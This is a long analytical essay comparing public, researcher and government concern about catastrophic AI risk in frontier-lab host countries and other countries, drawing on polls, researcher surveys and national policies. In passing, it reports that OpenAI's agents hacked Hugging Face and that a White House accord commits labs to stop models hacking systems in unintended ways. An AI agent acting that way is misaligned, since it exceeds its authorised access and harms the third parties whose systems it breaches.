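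These margins cover only random sampling error and assume that the sample represents the country. Ipsos considers its samples in the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea representative of adults under 75, but says that the people it reaches online in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand are more urban, better educated or richer than the population. The very high figures in Southeast Asia therefore describe these groups rather than the whole population. People without internet access may never have thought about AI, and nobody knows whether including them would raise or lower the figures.

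In the 2025 poll, Ipsos interviewed about 1,800 of the 2,200 Indian respondents face to face and the other 400 online. People tend to answer differently in person, often more agreeably, which makes India hard to compare with countries where everyone answered online. The sample also covers only the upper and middle social classes in cities and towns, so it leaves out the villages, where most Indians live.

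The Indian results also changed in a way that is hard to explain by events. The share who saw a real threat from an AI defence system fell by 15 points, from 72% in 2024 to 57% in 2025. This may not mean that Indians became calmer about AI in particular, because the figures for all nine other threats also fell, by between 9 and 16 points. Fear of hacking dropped by 15 points and fear of an epidemic by 14. Even the share expecting an armed conflict with another country fell by 14 points, although India and Pakistan had exchanged missile strikes in May 2025.

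India's worry about AI fell by 15 points, but its worry about the nine other threats also fell by about 13 points on average, so only about two points of the drop could be specific to AI. When worry about ten unrelated threats falls together, the most likely cause is a change in who answered or how they used the scale. The drop moved India from first place to joint last among the five countries, and it is the main reason host countries look more worried than the others in 2025 but not in 2024. The US figure went from 64% in 2023 to 60% in 2024 and back to 64% in 2025.

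### What they were answering

The questions also raise doubts, regardless of the sample. Ipsos' report on the 2024 poll words the rogue AI question in two ways. In the summary chart, the program causes havoc in the respondent's own country, but in the chart of results by country, it causes havoc globally. Both charts give an average of 35%, so they evidently show the same answers, but readers can't tell which version people saw.

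This difference in wording matters for the proximity claim. A Malaysian who expects a disaster in California could say yes to the global version and no to the national one. An American might say yes to both, since a rogue AI would probably appear first near the labs. The national wording should therefore favor yes answers in host countries. If Ipsos used that wording, the fact that host countries don't rank highest is stronger evidence against the claim than if it asked about the whole world.

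The time limit is a bigger problem. Respondents had to say whether a rogue AI was likely to cause havoc in 2025, which was only a couple of months away. Many people who take catastrophic AI risk seriously expect it to arrive years later, and they would have answered "unlikely". If closeness to the labs makes people better informed, it could lower the share who say "likely" about the next year. Bricker's list of threats also covers the next twelve months, although the chart for the AI question omits the time limit.

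The two questions also cover different things. An AI-based defence system is a weapon, and people may picture a drone swarm or a missile system run by the military. They could answer without thinking about a company's chatbot or a model that helps to build its successor, which are what frontier labs worry about. People in countries with a hostile neighbour might well react more strongly to the word "defence", whatever they think about AI. The rogue AI question doesn't have this problem, but its phrase "significant havoc" could cover a failed update that grounded flights. Ipsos itself was surprised that the average had not risen after a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world in July 2024, a failure that had nothing to do with rogue AI.

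Another result in the 2025 poll suggests that few respondents pictured the end of humanity. Ipsos asked people how prepared they personally were for each of the ten threats. In India 64% said they were prepared for an AI defence system that broke free and threatened humanity, as did 38% in South Korea, 30% in the United States, 22% in Britain and 16% in Japan. Nobody can sensibly prepare for the loss of human control over AI, so these people must have pictured something milder or simply said yes. Either way, "a real threat" need not mean a catastrophic one. Indians were also the most confident of all 30 nationalities that their government could respond (70%, compared with 47% of Americans), and this trust may affect how people answer.

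Finally, people differ in how willing they are to give an opinion. On the 2024 question, 27% of Japanese respondents chose neither "likely" nor "unlikely", compared with 22% in Britain, 20% in the United States, 14% in South Korea, 12% in India and 7% in China. Japan's very low 21% therefore partly reflects people who didn't give an opinion. Among those who did, the share who thought the havoc likely was 29% in Japan, 34% in China, 35% in Britain, 41% in South Korea, 43% in the United States and 60% in India. The gap between Japan and the other countries shrinks, but the hosts still average 37% and the comparison countries 43%.

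### General unease ranks the countries differently

Questions about everyday worries give the proximity claim much stronger support. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in many countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. Half of Americans said they were more concerned, compared with 19% of Indians and 16% of South Koreans. The American lead over South Korea was 34 points on this question, but 4 points on Ipsos' 2025 question about an escaped defence system. On the 2024 question about rogue AI, South Koreans were one point ahead.

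Pew's figures for these three countries are weaker evidence for the proximity claim than they appear, because Pew's question hardly touches on catastrophic risk. Respondents choose whether they are more concerned than excited about AI, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. A South Korean who uses AI every day, enjoys it and also fears that it might one day escape human control could reasonably choose the last answer, and Pew wouldn't count that person as mainly concerned. The results therefore depend on a country's enthusiasm for AI as much as on its fear.

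People can be both afraid of AI and enthusiastic about it. *The Ipsos AI Monitor 2026* (Ipsos, 2026), a survey of 32 countries, finds that people under 35 are the age group most likely to be nervous about AI (52%) and the most likely to be excited about it (56%). These figures add up to more than 100%, so at least 8% of people under 35 must be both. A country with many young, keen users of AI could therefore rank low on Pew's question and high on a question about danger.

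Ipsos also notes that attitudes in the Monitor have barely moved since a jump between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared, but the share who see a real threat from an escaped AI defence system has risen by four points in the past year. The polls differ in timing, since the Monitor appeared in June 2026, before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. If the next Monitor doesn't show a similar rise, that would be good evidence that people keep their fear of losing control of AI separate from their feelings about the AI they use.

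The countries rank differently again on worry about jobs. In the 2024 poll, 64% of Chinese respondents thought AI was likely to destroy many jobs in their country in 2025, compared with 59% to 62% in South Korea, the United States, Britain and India, and 42% in Japan. The hosts average 62% and the comparison countries 54%. Only 4 of the 20 picks give a gap at least that large, but nearly all of it comes from Japan. The written summary in the same report gives Japan's figure as 65%. This is probably a mistake, because Ipsos' *Predictions 2026 Report* (2025) lists Japan as the lowest of 30 countries a year later, at 46%.

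By then the average share expecting many jobs to disappear had reached 67%. Indonesia and Singapore were highest, at 76%, and neither has a frontier lab. The share had risen most since 2024 in Britain, Poland and Singapore, by nine points each, followed by the United States, at eight. These rises don't clearly point to a frontier effect, because Poland and Singapore rose as much as Britain and more than the United States.

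Job worries and fear of losing control of AI can also differ within one country. India ranks first by far among the six on rogue AI but fifth on job losses, while China ranks first on job losses but fourth on rogue AI. In China 77% also expected AI to create many new jobs, the highest share of any country in the 2024 poll, so many Chinese respondents must have expected both. Answers about jobs partly show how people think AI will change the economy, but they are a poor measure of worry about catastrophe.

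A poll in a single country can't show whether people in frontier countries worry more. El Baz and Bach (2026), in *Americans Say AI Benefits Are Not Worth the Risks*, report that half of Americans see AI as a critical threat to the country's vital interests over the next decade, but a comparison would require asking people in places like Tokyo and Delhi the same question. The ten-year horizon suits catastrophic risk better than Ipsos' twelve months, though a threat to vital interests could just as easily mean losing the race to China.

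One recent survey suggests more concern about AI in Asia, though it didn't sample the general public. Between February and April 2026, the United Nations collected about 1,300 assessments of 28 global risks from people in government, business, civil society, universities and international organisations. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (2026), AI risks and financial instability stood out among respondents in East and Southeast Asia, while those in Europe and North America were more concerned about war and geopolitical tension. East Asia includes China, which hosts frontier labs, so the result doesn't separate host countries from others. "AI risks" can also cover anything from job losses to extinction.

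Yet in this survey AI stood out more in Asia than in North America, where most of the labs are. We would expect the reverse if people in Asia neglected AI risk because they live far from the labs. Specialists outside Asia worry about AI too. In the *AXA Future Risks Report 2026* (2026), which Ipsos produced with the insurer AXA, experts put AI at the top of their concerns, ahead of climate change. AI may therefore stand out in a region simply because people there worry less about war.

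## Do AI researchers in frontier countries worry more?

Surveys of AI researchers lean slightly against the idea that those in frontier countries worry more. In 2023, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similar catastrophe was 10% among researchers who took their first degree in Asia and 5% among those who took it in North America or Europe. This gap is less reliable than it looks, and because the comparison is between continents, it doesn't show whether researchers from China differ from those from Japan, South Korea and India.

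### What the largest survey found

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the 2023 round. They emailed people who had published at six leading AI venues, offered them $50 and received 2,778 responses, from 15% of the people they reached.

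Two of the questions concerned catastrophe. In one, researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. In the other, they imagined high-level machine intelligence (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) and divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The table gives the median answers, in percent, by the region where respondents took their first degree.

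| Outcome | Asia | North America | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar disempowerment | 10 | 5 | 5 (Europe only) |
| Machine intelligence extremely bad | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| On balance bad | 10 | 15 | 17.5 |
| Neutral | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| On balance good | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| Extremely good | 15 | 10 | 10 |

The Asian group worries more only in the first row, where the question asks directly about extinction. On the second question, researchers in every region gave the worst outcome 5%, and those who studied in Asia were more hopeful overall. Similarly, members of the public in some countries were more willing than those in others to call any dramatic event likely.

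Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* makes a related objection, that wording a question around extinction inflates the concern it measures. The article also points to AI Impacts' links with effective altruism, a movement that ranks AI among the gravest threats to humanity. Inflation would do little harm to a comparison of regions if it raised everyone's answers equally, but the table suggests that it may not.

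A small shift in answers can also move the median a lot when many people answer 5% and many others 10%, because the median jumps to 10% once half the group answers 10% or more. In 2023 about 47% of respondents did so, averaging over the three versions of the extinction question. In the 2024 round it was 51%, and the median for the main version doubled from 5% to 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site. The same could have happened between regions. If 50% of the Asian group and 45% of everyone else had answered 10% or more, the medians would have been 10% and 5%.

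### Why continents are a poor test

North America contains the United States, Europe contains Britain, and Asia contains China as well as all three comparison countries. Suppose that three in five of the Asian group studied in China. A median of 10% means that at least half of the group gave 10% or more. That could happen if five in six of the Chinese-educated researchers and none of the others gave such answers, which would be strong evidence for the proximity claim, or if only one in six of the Chinese-educated researchers and all of the others did, which would be strong evidence against it.

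Grace and colleagues also grouped people by where they studied, so an engineer with a degree from Delhi and a job at a California lab counts as Asian in the table.

The researchers compared samples of respondents and non-respondents and found that people in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee. Payment may have contributed, since the payment service couldn't send money to some countries, where respondents could only donate their $50 to charity. In a pilot, people offered money responded at a much higher rate than people who weren't. In countries without payment, those who replied may therefore have been unusually interested in the subject, which could push their estimates up.

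### Timelines split more clearly than fears

The only comparison between individual countries comes from the first AI Impacts survey, in 2016, and it covers only predicted dates. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median respondent from China expected high-level machine intelligence in 28 years, and the median US respondent expected it in 76. Country again refers to where respondents did their undergraduate study. The regional figures were 30 years for Asia and 74 for North America.

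By 2023 the gap had narrowed, with researchers who studied in Asia expecting such machines 11 years earlier than everyone else. The 2016 gap was measured against North Americans alone, so the two aren't strictly comparable.

Among researchers who publish at the leading venues, those who studied in Asia have consistently expected advanced AI sooner than those who studied in North America. This counts against one version of the distance explanation, in which experts in Asia ignore catastrophic risk because advanced AI seems remote to them. But researchers can expect powerful AI soon without fearing it, and the Asian group gave hopeful answers about its long-run effects.

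### The 2024 round

AI Impacts published its latest survey results in September 2026, but respondents answered in December 2024, before any of this year's incidents. Portfolio reports that 19,874 invitations drew 2,052 replies, and the researchers analysed 1,580 of them. On average, respondents put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 18.3%, and about a quarter put it at 25% or more. Portfolio gives these results only for the whole sample, not by region.

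The same researchers rated other dangers as more pressing. About 83% thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with the wrong goals. Portfolio also cites a separate study that let more than 4,000 AI researchers name any worry, in which only 3% gave existential risk as their main concern. How worried a country's researchers seem about catastrophe could therefore depend on whether a survey raises the topic.

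The survey is weakest on researchers at frontier companies, the group the proximity claim is most specific about. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey expect they reached too few of these people, because frontier companies now publish less at the venues that supplied the invitation list. Industry researchers in general were already less likely to reply in 2023, when they were 61% as common among respondents as among people who didn't reply. Those who did reply had the same median as academics, 5%, but most industry researchers don't work at a frontier lab, so this is only weak evidence that insiders are no more worried than others.

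*Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, describes video interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research recorded with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10%, which he finds absurdly high. The median in AI Impacts' much broader sample is also 10%, so Nanda's estimate is fairly ordinary for the field. Palisade admits that it found its interviewees through its own contacts and that safety teams are overrepresented, so the interviews can't show what a typical lab employee thinks.

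### Scepticism in China, as others describe it

The 25 interviews in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) give a different impression of China. Interviewees who knew Chinese research circles reported widespread scepticism about the possibility of runaway self-improvement in AI systems. A professor from China said that people on Weibo, a Chinese social network, think it is years away, and that Chinese AI companies mostly want to make money from applications.

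Interviewees with a European perspective, including from Germany and Britain, described similar scepticism, and a PhD student contrasted it with Silicon Valley's "completely different mindset". If this is right, the main divide is between Silicon Valley and everywhere else, and two of the three host countries are on the same side as Germany, which has no frontier lab. That would fit the claim that living and working among the people who build frontier models makes researchers worry more, but not the claim that hosting labs makes a whole country worry more.

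The paper calls these comparisons speculative because it has so little data on them. Most of the evidence about China is second-hand, and Weibo users are not AI researchers. A researcher who thinks runaway self-improvement is impossible may still worry a great deal about someone using AI to make a pathogen.

### Who signs, and who gets asked

Signatures on public statements seem like stronger evidence than survey answers, because signers put their reputations behind them. The two most relevant statements are the 2023 sentence on extinction risk, which the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, and an October 2025 call to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and the public supports it. Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing signed both, so concern about catastrophe extends to senior researchers in China too.

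Signature counts by country are of little use without the number of people who could have signed. For example, dividing signatures by staff numbers widened Anthropic's lead over Google in the July 2026 letter from AI company employees.

Grace and colleagues' survey allows a crude version of this correction for regions. Among the 1,609 people in its regional comparison of timelines, 39% had studied in Asia, 31% in Europe and 26% in North America. If a statement had twice as many signatories from North America as from Asia, dividing by these shares would raise the ratio to three to one. If the numbers were equal, North America would lead by three to two. For single countries, the same correction would lower China's position, because it has so many researchers, and could raise that of a smaller country such as Britain or South Korea. The correction is imperfect because it sorts people by where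 they studied, while most lists of signatories sort them by employer. Researchers who studied in Asia and moved to California would count towards Asia's workforce and North America's signatures, which makes Asia look less concerned than it is.

Invitations also distort the picture. American nonprofits organised both statements, wrote them in English and relied partly on people they already knew. A researcher in Osaka who never heard of the statement and one who read it and disagreed would both be missing from the list. A professor at a Chinese university may also have more to fear from joining an American campaign than a professor at Stanford.

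Academic articles have the same problem. Grace and colleagues cite a 2024 Science article in which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 co-authors warned of extreme risks from AI. Four of the 25 worked at universities in China, and none worked in Japan, South Korea or India. This is weak evidence for the proximity claim, because China probably has far more prominent AI researchers than the other three countries together. If two-thirds of the suitable candidates in the four countries were in China, four independent invitations would all go there by chance about one time in five. The invitations probably weren't independent either, because co-authors tend to suggest their colleagues.

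These lists and the survey give different pictures of concern in Asia. People working in Asia seem scarce on lists that depend on personal contacts, but AI Impacts tried to contact everyone who had published at its chosen venues and found that researchers who had studied in Asia were at least as worried as the rest. Asian researchers' apparent silence may therefore be partly due to how organisers find signatories, though the survey also misses people who publish only in Japanese, Korean or Chinese.

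The number of safety papers credited to each country depends on how safety is defined. The AI Impacts surveys define it as any AI research that aims mainly to reduce risks rather than to improve capabilities. A Japanese paper on preventing robots from injuring factory workers would qualify, as would an Indian paper on bias in loan decisions. A definition limited to catastrophic risk would exclude both, so a country could rank lower under it for the same research. Under either definition, the counts also need to be divided by the number of AI researchers, because a country that publishes more AI papers overall will usually publish more on safety.

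Organisations that specialise in catastrophic risk are easier to recognise, and several that produced evidence for this section are in host countries. AI Impacts is in Berkeley, and the fellowship that produced the survey discussed next is in Cambridge, England. Worried people may have gathered in these places, and the average researcher in a host country could still be no more worried than one in Seoul.

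### Does familiarity matter more than location?

Some researchers may worry less because they don't know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested this by surveying 111 AI experts, mostly academics, on how well they knew several ideas from AI safety and whether they agreed with statements such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". One of the ideas was instrumental convergence, the theory that advanced AI systems would pursue similar sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals. About 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well.

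The experts who knew least about these ideas worried least. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people), 15% thought we could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But only about 26 people were familiar with it, so the 15% is about four people. Experts who knew about instrumental convergence were less likely to think the risks were overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which means familiarity with the concept accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

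A small group of safety researchers may explain much of even that correlation between familiarity and concern. They made up about 9% of Field's sample, and most of them came through the fellowship that funded his work. They know the concepts because of their jobs, and they strongly disagreed that the risks are overstated. Their average agreement was 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Adding a few such people to a survey would produce a correlation even if familiarity made no difference among everyone else.

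Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. In an experiment within his survey, Field randomly assigned participants to read one of four short passages, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions moved slightly towards more concern, but too little for him to rule out chance. The experiment could have detected only a large effect, because 87 people continued past this stage, about 22 per passage. A few minutes of reading is also a poor test of how years of familiarity with a field affect opinions.

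The AI Impacts survey has far more respondents and points in the same direction. Researchers who had thought a lot about the question gave extinction or similar disempowerment a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. These figures are safer to use than a second comparison in the same paper, in which 71% of people who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of the others. Another table puts the median for people who had thought more at 5%, which is impossible if 71% of them answered above 10%. Unless the two tables sort people differently, one of them is wrong.

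Familiarity could explain a gap between countries only if researchers in host countries also knew more about AI safety than researchers elsewhere. Field doesn't report which countries his respondents came from, so his survey can't show whether this is true. His questions may also favour people who read English. A researcher in Tokyo could understand the problem of supervising a system more capable than its supervisors without recognising the phrase "scalable oversight". Knowledge of the field isn't confined to the United States and Britain, since researchers at Peking University led one of the two literature reviews from which Field took his terms.

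Researchers who studied in Asia gave a median estimate of extinction risk twice as high as Western researchers did, which is the opposite of what would happen if they worried less because they knew less. Location and familiarity with the topic could still both matter, with the effect of one hiding the other. Grace and colleagues published anonymised data that other researchers could use to compare people who studied in different regions but had given the subject the same amount of thought. If the Asian group still gave higher estimates, neither distance from the labs nor a lack of interest in the topic could explain the difference.

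## Do the American and British governments act on catastrophic risk more than Japan's and India's?

Britain and the United States do better than Japan and India on the four-part document test only because of their officials' statements and their spending on testing. By the start of December 2026, none of the four national governments had imposed binding safety duties on developers of the most capable models. The only such duties in the four countries come from American states.

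The test has four questions, covering naming the risk, binding duties, testing and limits. A clear yes earns one point and a partial yes earns half a point. Several of the half points are judgement calls.

### Washington tests models but doesn't regulate them

The main federal document is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), subtitled "Winning the Race". It opens with a statement from Donald Trump that the country must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan also warns that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future". According to Cybersecurity Dive, these risks include new kinds of cyberattack and help with building weapons of mass destruction. Bullock (2025) welcomed the warning in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*.

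Both are forms of misuse by people. The closest the plan comes to discussing loss of control is its call for research on making AI systems more predictable and controllable. It presents predictability and control mainly as requirements for using AI in defence and other settings where lives are at stake. The plan gets half a point for naming catastrophic risk.

The American score stays at half a point after the White House accord of 29 September 2026, although there is a case for a full point. Trump signed the accord with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI two months after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text. The companies promise to monitor their models' "capabilities and alignment" and make sure that the models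 "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Such hacking would be a small loss of control, but the quoted commitments don't mention mass death or a lasting loss of human control.

The Action Plan assigned CAISI to work with developers to evaluate the national security risks of frontier models. CAISI cannot issue regulations, as Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* notes, and the plan also directs it to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship. The government has renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and gives it about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. The American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, so Britain spends roughly sixty times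 as much on its institute relative to the size of its economy.

That comparison leaves out the intelligence agencies. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, told several departments to build a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other trusted partners. The order's benchmarks measure only cyber abilities, so a model could be harmless by that standard and still help someone make a pathogen.

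The United States gets a full point for testing because a federal body tests for some catastrophic hazards. A stricter judge might take off half a point for the small budget and the emphasis on cyberattacks.

The United States gets no points for binding duties because, under Section 3(c), the order can't be read as authorising any mandatory licence, clearance or permit for new AI models. The rules of the voluntary scheme weren't public either. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, asked Trump to publish the framework and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier models.

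The accord didn't change this. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it "morally binding". Each company agrees to set up internal controls and a team to check them, use an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee the work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies don't have to use a common testing method or an auditor chosen by the government. The signatories do accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later, which leaves room for a law.

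The federal government doesn't accept limits on development or release either. On the day of the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, 2026, *Fact Sheet*). People who fear catastrophe have used the word superintelligence for years for what they fear, but Trump uses it to celebrate American technology. Counting how often governments mention superintelligence would therefore make Washington look far more worried than it is.

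### The states and the labs have gone further

The clearest law on catastrophic AI risk in the four countries is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold only very expensive models reach. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

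That definition covers both misuse and loss of control. The largest developers must publish and follow a plan for managing these risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. But California doesn't test models itself, and the law lets a company release a dangerous model as long as it discloses and reports what the law requires.

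New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The legislature first passed a version that would have barred large developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated a version that dropped this ban and relied on disclosure, bringing it closer to California's law. Illinois lawmakers also took up frontier models in 2026.

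The federal government has tried to stop the states from regulating AI. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and he threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that some state AI laws are invalid because they conflict with federal rules. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that none of these measures is a statute. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to override state law.

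The labs disagree with one another. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called the accord "a significant positive step". Dario Amodei wants limits on the rate of progress, which the accord doesn't contain. On 30 November, according to WSOC-TV, Amodei said that Anthropic would delay the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety. The federal government had not imposed this small limit on any company.

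The federal scores could soon rise if the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, becomes law. It would require developers to report incidents, hire independent auditors and keep assessing their models' safety. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development or use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). The United States would gain a full point each for binding duties and for naming catastrophic risk, and at least half a point for accepting limits.

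The original bill would also bar states from adding obligations on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, which make up most of what California requires. Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would also require developers to disclose and audit work on recursive self-improvement, but her Republican co-author hasn't agreed to the changes. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Trump can veto bills until January 2029. Crowell & Moring therefore consider the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

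### Britain funds testing and postpones the law

Britain has named catastrophic risk more plainly than the American, Japanese or Indian governments. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He was drawing on a letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) had written to him the day before. The institute believes, though it is highly uncertain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. It found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

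AISI's remit moved towards catastrophic risk in February 2025, although its change of name that month looked at the time like a retreat. The government said that the institute would focus on the most serious risks and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In a statement to Parliament, which Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces, the technology secretary also tied the institute more closely to defence and national security bodies and announced a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

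AISI now employs more than 100 technical experts, the AI minister said in a speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). A minister told the House of Lords in June that AISI had run more than 30 tests in a couple of months against red lines that include self-replication and deception, according to a transcript of the exchange, *Artificial Intelligence* (Westminster Brief, 2026). AISI was also one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, according to the same transcript.

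The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the British government added £120 million for AISI in the October budget, along with money for a laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* gives a larger figure of £500 million in new spending, but that covers cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils as well as tests of frontier AI.

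AISI has no power to stop a model's release, and it depends on companies for access to their models. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes its position as delicate as calls for regulation grow. A law might strengthen its position with Google DeepMind in London, but could also make American companies less willing to share unreleased models.

Britain has discussed a frontier AI law for more than two years. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government promised to look for suitable legislation on the developers of the most powerful models. In April 2026 Narayan repeated the government's view that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems "at the point of use", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). When a member of the Lords asked about AI legislation in July, a minister pointed to a "regulation for growth Bill" and to AISI,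 according to a transcript from Westminster Brief.

The British government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. The next day, the MP Alex Sobel was due to present a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government would not support the bill but was exploring narrower action on national security risks.

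Ministers then used stronger language. On 12 October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told companies not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control. The bill the government is advancing, on cyber security and resilience, covers essential services such as health, energy and water, along with data centres and managed IT providers. In *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the Cabinet Office said only that the government would "explore" strengthening the bill against loss of control. That might better prepare a hospital or water company for a rogue AI system, but the announcement proposed no duty on the company that trained the system.

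Britain therefore gets full points for naming the risk and testing for it, but none for binding duties, since Burnham has so far asked companies to be transparent rather than requiring it. It gets half a point for limits. Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree in 2027 that people must always be able to step in when AI goes wrong, and a minister has publicly told companies to hold back systems they can't control, but the government has set no limit of its own.

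### Japan has a law without penalties

Japan passed its AI promotion law in May 2025, and it came fully into force that September. Neither Britain nor the American federal government has a national AI statute, but Japan's is mostly about encouraging research and use. It set up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister, with all cabinet ministers as members, and requires the government to write a basic plan.

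The harms listed in the law are crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement, which fall under general unease about AI. Companies must cooperate with government measures, and officials can investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights and then give guidance or advice. But the law has no fines and no special rules for the most capable models. Japan scores zero for binding duties, although an official could fairly object that Japanese companies often follow guidance without being legally obliged to.

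The best evidence that Japan names catastrophic risk comes from its diplomacy. As chair of the G7 group of rich democracies in 2023, it led the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code lists risks for developers to look for, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, offensive cyber abilities, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The list was one of the most explicit that any group of governments had adopted at the time. Half a point seems fair, because Japan helped write the list but left most of it out of its own law. Someone who thinks a government should get full credit for an international text it led would give a full point.

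Japan's cabinet approved the first basic plan for AI in December 2025. It mainly aims to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, and it treats trustworthiness as a way to get there. The government intended to revise the plan often, so a score based on the first version could soon be out of date.

The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs is similar in tone. Its signatories promise an approach to AI that "promotes entrepreneurship and innovation", built on secure supplies of minerals, energy and chips. A joint statement is weak evidence of any one signatory's priorities, and this one is about economic partnership, so its emphasis on growth doesn't show that Japanese officials are unconcerned about catastrophic risk.

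The Japan AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024 inside a government agency that promotes information technology. Its guide to evaluating AI systems covers toxic output, misinformation, fairness, privacy, security, explainability and high-risk or unintended uses, among other topics. An evaluator could test whether a system helps with weapons under "high-risk use", but most of the list deals with everyday harms. The institute had only a few dozen staff at the end of 2025, when the government said it would double that number and eventually aim for about 200, as in Britain.

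Japan gets half a point for testing because of its institute's breadth and size. The argument for a full point is that the institute has the right contacts, since Anthropic signed a cooperation agreement with it in October 2025. If the expansion goes ahead and the new staff test frontier models for dangerous abilities, Japan would have as strong a claim to a full point as the United States.

### India lists loss of control but spends little on it

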